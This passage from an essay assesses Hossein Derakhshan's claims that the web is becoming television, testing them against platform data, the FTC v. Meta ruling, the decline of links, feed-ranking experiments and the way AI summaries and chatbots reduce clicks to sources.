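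The article contains his clearest reversal. He calls the filter bubble, the idea that platforms enclose people among views like their own, a "now discredited theory". He writes that people meet plenty of opposing ideas and that exposure has little to do with what they believe. In 2016 he had said that feeds radicalised people by showing them nothing from outside to challenge them. He doesn't mention this earlier claim, which is hard to reconcile with the new one.

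To explain what is still dangerous, he distinguishes "reality", meaning what people know, from "truth", meaning shared gut feelings about how things are and ought to be. These terms are confusing, because a personalised truth is a contradiction if truth is shared by definition. He also gives no evidence that gut feelings have drifted apart. His examples vary widely in seriousness. One is listening to a Spotify playlist through earbuds on public transport, but people could already listen to their own music there with a portable cassette player in 1980.

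His example of health insurance is much stronger. Suppose 100 people buy insurance and ten of them will need treatment costing $10,000 each. If nobody can tell who will fall ill, everyone pays $1,000 to cover the cost. If the insurer can predict who will, it can charge those ten people $10,000 each and the other 90 nothing, so the sick lose the protection insurance was meant to give them. This is a real threat to solidarity, but it comes from prediction by institutions and would exist even without social media feeds.

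In 2015 Derakhshan argued that the web was turning into television. In a later post on the LSE's media blog, he presents television as one of the things people used to have in common, recalling when millions woke up to the same radio shows and watched the same evening news. He adds that generative AI allows companies to vary the content itself as well as its selection and order, and that advertisers already do this.

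The blog post also describes his doctoral research, in which people use someone else's Spotify account for a few weeks. He got the method from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had people break everyday rules, for instance by haggling over fixed supermarket prices, to expose habits that nobody notices. Participants find unfamiliar playlists in unfamiliar places and start to imagine the account's owner. When they get their own accounts back, some of what they find no longer appeals to them. It's a clever way to make personalisation visible, though we may learn little about how people form political views from their attachment to their playlists.

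### A market in feed algorithms

Derakhshan's most practical proposal is "platform neutrality", which he set out on his site in 2022 or later. The law would force a platform to separate its basic code, algorithms and users' data, so that people could use other companies' algorithms on it. A user might buy a Facebook feed that explains its priorities and lets parents adjust what their children see, or a plug-in for Google Maps that favours routes past local shops. He expects competition to solve the problems of monopoly, transparency, accountability and privacy.

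Others have developed the same idea under the name middleware, meaning independent software that sits between a platform and its users. Singh (2025), in *Social Media Through Middleware*, argues that it could give users more control but needs regulation to succeed. The campaign People vs Big Tech wants platforms to ask new users who should select the posts they see, and says the social network Bluesky already offers such a choice. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) calls for a right to use independent software in the Digital Fairness Act, a law the European Commission was due to propose in late 2026. It cites independent apps for Reddit and Twitter as proof that such software is fairly easy to build. But companies can easily stop these apps, as they did in 2023, when Twitter banned them and Reddit introduced fees that led several popular ones to close.

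Derakhshan's analogy should have made him more cautious about monopoly. He compares the plan to the separation of computer hardware, operating systems and other software, which he says transformed personal computing in the 1990s. In his comparison, feed algorithms correspond to operating systems, where Microsoft became so dominant that the American government sued it in 1998. The plan could also worsen privacy, because a feed algorithm has to know what users and their friends post and like, and each new supplier may be another company with access to that data.

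It is also unclear how many people would use a choice of algorithms. On the LSE blog, Derakhshan compares algorithms to electricity and running water, which people hardly notice until they fail. Users who don't notice the algorithm won't look for another, and those who do notice it might choose the most entertaining one, given his 2017 remarks about tired workers.

Even if the plan worked, it would mainly address his 2015 complaint, that a few companies decide what everyone sees. It could worsen the problem he raised in 2020, because many competing algorithms would divide the public further than one does. The exception would be a feed that many people chose. A public broadcaster, for example, could offer one that showed everyone who picked it the same main stories, much as the evening news does.

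## What platform records and experiments show, 2020–2026

In June 2016 Nicola Mendelsohn, a Facebook vice president, told a conference in London that the platform would probably be "all video" within five years (Zillman, 2016, *Why Facebook Could Be ‘All Video’ in 5 Years*). Mendelsohn said text was declining every year, and Nieman Lab (2016) reported that users watched videos on Facebook 8 billion times a day, up from 1 billion a year earlier. Derakhshan thought the forecast confirmed what he had noticed after prison. In IBTimes UK he also quoted her explanation that video helps people digest more information more quickly, which is close to the opposite of what Postman believed.

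The five years in Mendelsohn's prediction ended in June 2021. Two months later, *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (Stepanov, 2021) gave Facebook's first figures on what Americans saw in the main feed. Friends and family accounted for 57 percent of the posts, and nearly 13 percent of views were of posts with links. Mendelsohn was therefore wrong that it would be "all" video, but video did come to dominate a few years later.

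### Strangers' videos replace friends' posts

The best evidence comes from a lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission filed in December 2020, accusing Facebook, now Meta, of monopolising the market for apps that people use to keep up with friends. Meta replied that it competed with TikTok and YouTube, so evidence that people still spent little time on their friends' posts helped its case. The judge ruled for Meta in late 2025. His opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), relies on Meta's internal records from January 2025. Americans spent 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, above all Reels, which are short clips from strangers that an algorithm recommends.

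Memex's *Social media is turning us into mobile couch potatoes* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for 2023 as 22 and 11 percent, but describes them as shares of content, whereas the court describes shares of time. The two measures can differ widely. Someone who reads nine written posts for five seconds each and then watches a one-minute video spends 57 percent of the time on video, although nine of the ten posts are text. The court's figures therefore show that video takes up most of people's attention on these apps, but not that it has replaced nearly everything else in the feed.

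They also leave out private messages. The judge found that users now post much less in public and mostly send things to individual friends or group chats. Public posting has become more like television, with a few people performing and the rest watching, but people who argue about a clip in a group chat are still reading and writing.

In 2015 Derakhshan asked whether people's habits were changing by themselves or following the platforms' rules. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that both played a part. Phones and mobile data improved, so people could watch video anywhere. Their lists of Facebook friends filled up with people they no longer knew, and they posted less. Eventually Instagram staff warned that the app was running out of friends' posts to show. TikTok showed that an app could succeed with nothing but recommended videos, and Meta copied it. Instagram's head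 testified that the company had put Reels into every tab of the app.

The court treated the move to strangers' videos as a response to consumer preferences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. That was a reasonable answer to the legal question of whether Meta had let its product get worse, but it doesn't settle Derakhshan's question, because people can spend hours on something they would, on reflection, prefer to do less.

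In one respect the new feed is very unlike television. Meta notes that different people seldom see the same content. In its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), the most popular post in the American feed between April and June reached 38.9 million accounts, but the top 20 posts together made up only about 0.03 percent of views. This fits Derakhshan's later worry about mass personalisation much better than his original comparison with television.

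### The television argument returns without him

In 2025 the American journalist Derek Thompson used Meta's figures in *Everything Is Television* to argue that social media, podcasts and AI apps were all turning into television. His definition comes from the critic Raymond Williams, who wrote in 1974 that earlier media offered separate items, such as a book or a play, whereas television offered a continuous "flow". By that standard TikTok is more like television than NBC is, because no single video matters and another always follows.

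Thompson writes that video takes up more than 80 percent of people's time on Facebook and more than 90 percent on Instagram, but in the passage he quotes from Meta's brief, the company claims only "a majority".

In *Why is the Internet Becoming TV?*, Newport accepted that internet media was becoming more like television, though he pointed out that books and films were surviving well enough in their old forms. He attributed the trend to money. Online video and traditional television together should bring in $1 trillion a year by 2030, so companies with the technology to compete for that market were bound to try. He also found some comfort in the change because people who see these apps as television can turn them off, though one of his readers replied that many people can't.

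Neither Thompson nor Newport mentions Derakhshan, though Newport had quoted his 2015 essay in an earlier post. Thompson may well have reached the idea independently, since he draws directly on Postman. Both now leave out Derakhshan's argument about links, which is the part that the platforms' own records support most.

### Links almost disappear from Facebook

Posts with links made up just under 13 percent of views in Facebook's American feed in 2021. Their share was down to 2.1 percent by the end of 2024, according to a figure in Social Media Today, and 1.1 percent by the spring of 2026, according to Meta. Part of the early fall may come from a change in counting, because Stepanov (2022) announced in *Widely Viewed Content Report, First Quarter 2022* that Facebook would count links only when they showed a preview. That change can't explain why the share fell by about half after 2024.

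The rise of recommended posts explains some of the decline in links. In Meta's figures for the spring of 2026, links appeared in roughly one in 200 views of recommended posts, compared with one in 30 views of posts from Pages that people followed. But friends rarely posted links either, at about one in 70 views. Many of the remaining links led to more video, with YouTube the most widely seen outside site and TikTok the third.

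Low numbers alone don't prove that Meta holds links back, because users may have stopped posting them. But Social Media Today says Meta did lower the priority of links as it moved away from news. In December 2025, ten years after Derakhshan said that "dollars" had replaced the link as the web's currency, Meta went further. It told some users that they could post only two links a month unless they paid for a subscription, according to the notice that Social Media Today reproduced. The test was limited, and Tobitt (2025), in *Facebook tests charging creators and businesses to post more than two links*, adds that it reportedly excluded news publishers.

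The evidence about X is more contested. Derakhshan told Nieman Storyboard in 2017 that Twitter was the friendliest platform for text and links apart from Medium, and joked that this explained its poor performance as a public company. Elon Musk, after buying the platform, advised users to put links in a reply to their own post, which he said "just stops lazy linking" (Techish, 2025). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has since denied that X penalises links. Roboin's *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025) found no such penalty in the code X had published. In April 2026 Bier said people were clicking on links more than ever, according to Roboin's *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026).

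That same month, *Analysis confirms links reduce engagement for news publishers on X/Twitter* (Owen, 2026) reported that, among thousands of posts from 18 news publishers, those with links got much less engagement. Both claims could be true, because a reader who follows a link leaves to read an article and may never come back to press "like". If X ranks posts by the likes and replies it expects them to get, it will push links down even without a rule against them. According to PPC Land, Musk said in an exchange with Mark Zuckerberg that X had not throttled posts with links for more than a year, which implies that a rule once existed.

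Publishers lost many readers as a result. In its forecast for 2025, the Reuters Institute at Oxford cited figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that traffic to news sites from Facebook had fallen by 67 percent in two years, and traffic from X by 50 percent. These falls partly reflect changes in what people wanted to read, but they are much better evidence than the three likes Derakhshan received.

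### Wikipedia loses readers as well

Derakhshan's 2017 article on Wikipedia was about its editors, but the recent decline in readers fits his argument better. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were down about 8 percent from the same months of 2024. It found the drop after improving its bot detection, because bots disguised as people had been inflating the count.

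Wikimedia gave two reasons for the fall. Search engines increasingly use AI to answer questions on their own pages, often with material from Wikipedia, and younger people look for information on social video platforms. Only the second is a move from text to television. Someone who reads an AI summary of a Wikipedia article is still reading, and may learn the same facts, but Wikipedia loses the visit and the chance that the reader will fix a mistake and become an editor. The foundation did not say how much of the fall each cause explained, so we can't tell from the figure how many readers Wikipedia lost to video.

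### Does video persuade more than text?

Whether any of this damages public reasoning is a separate question and much harder to test. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues published the most direct experiments on format in 2021, under the title *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. Across two studies, they randomly assigned 7,609 Americans to watch a short political video, read a written version of it, or see neither. They then asked participants whether they believed the events had happened and what they thought about the issue.

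People were clearly more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video, but video had only a small advantage in changing their attitudes or intentions. This counts against the idea that images overwhelm people's judgment in a way that words don't. It is also a reason to worry about fabricated videos, since video's main advantage was in convincing people that something had really happened.

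The experiments test Postman's argument less well. A transcript of a political advertisement still has slogans in place of an argument, and nobody in these studies read the kind of long, connected argument that he admired. To test it, researchers would need to compare, say, a 5,000-word article with a documentary and with 50 short clips on the same subject, and check what people understood and whether they could spot a contradiction. Experiments on persuasion also don't measure what Derakhshan claimed in MIT Technology Review, that people need more text than video "in order to remain rational animals".

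Video also has an advantage online that the researchers deliberately removed by giving each participant one item and asking them to pay attention to it. On a platform, people choose what to look at, and a video that persuades no better than an article will still have more influence if ten times as many people finish it.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested feed ranking with Meta's help on 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). For three months, some users kept the usual ranked feed and others saw the newest posts first.

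People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so Derakhshan was right in 2016 that ranking narrowed what people saw. They also saw more untrustworthy content. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge, where Derakhshan had predicted harm.

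Other researchers later objected that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the same election, so the ranked feed in the experiment probably contained less of it than usual. That makes the result a poor guide to how the algorithm normally works.

A 2023 experiment on X produced a different result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited nearly 5,000 American users without the company's help and assigned them to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in Nature in February 2026, reports that users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

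The researchers found a likely reason for this asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and users began to follow conservative activists, whom they still followed after returning to a chronological feed. This may also help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little, since the algorithm they switched off had already had years to influence whom people followed.

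The X experiment supports Derakhshan's complaint about who decides what people see, on a platform he had praised for its text. It does not support his complaint about images. It also fits badly with his claim that algorithms simply comfort people with what they already believe, since some users changed their minds. However, the researchers found no significant effect on party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

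Researchers can change partisan hostility by altering the content of a feed more directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes felt warmer toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. This suggests that Derakhshan was partly wrong in 2016, when he worried that feeds were too pleasant rather than too hostile.

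All three experiments compared one feed with another. None tested a return to a web of linked blogs, and even a chronological Facebook feed has very few links. The experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand adults while everyone else's stayed the same. If politicians have learned to speak in clips and newspapers have learned to write for the algorithm, both groups are affected, so comparing them won't reveal the damage. The Italian research on Berlusconi's television network could detect effects over decades because some towns got a good signal years before others. Social media feeds arrived almost everywhere at once, so a similar study would be difficult.

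### AI separates text from links

In 2025, Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora brought social media even closer to television, with endless feeds of videos that users generated with AI. Thompson expected most people to watch and very few to create, as on YouTube, where 4 percent of videos get 94 percent of the views. But an endless supply of video didn't guarantee an audience, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, about six months after launching it.

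Chatbots have been far more successful, and they fit Derakhshan's description of television poorly. They are mostly text, and using them is neither passive nor linear, since a person types a question, reads several paragraphs and can object or ask for more. If the web's decline had been mainly a decline in reading, chatbots would look like a recovery.

AI summaries lead few people to click on links, however. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because the searches that trigger them may differ from other searches, often being questions with a short answer. People clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits.

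In 2015 Derakhshan treated the decline of links and the decline of text as one loss. Chatbots can give people plenty of text with hardly any links, and this mostly harms writers. In a post on his site, Derakhshan describes attention as a relation between an "attender" and an "attendee" that has to exist before any other social act. A blogger who linked to a stranger's page created that relation between the stranger and new readers. When a chatbot paraphrases the page, readers may get everything useful in it without learning who wrote it.

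According to his Al Jazeera author page, Derakhshan is now a researcher at King's College London, where he studies how AI-driven, mass-personalised media affects society. Chatbots make that personalisation harder to observe. Two people with different Facebook feeds can still come across the same post and argue about it, but a chatbot can write each of them a different answer that nobody else sees.
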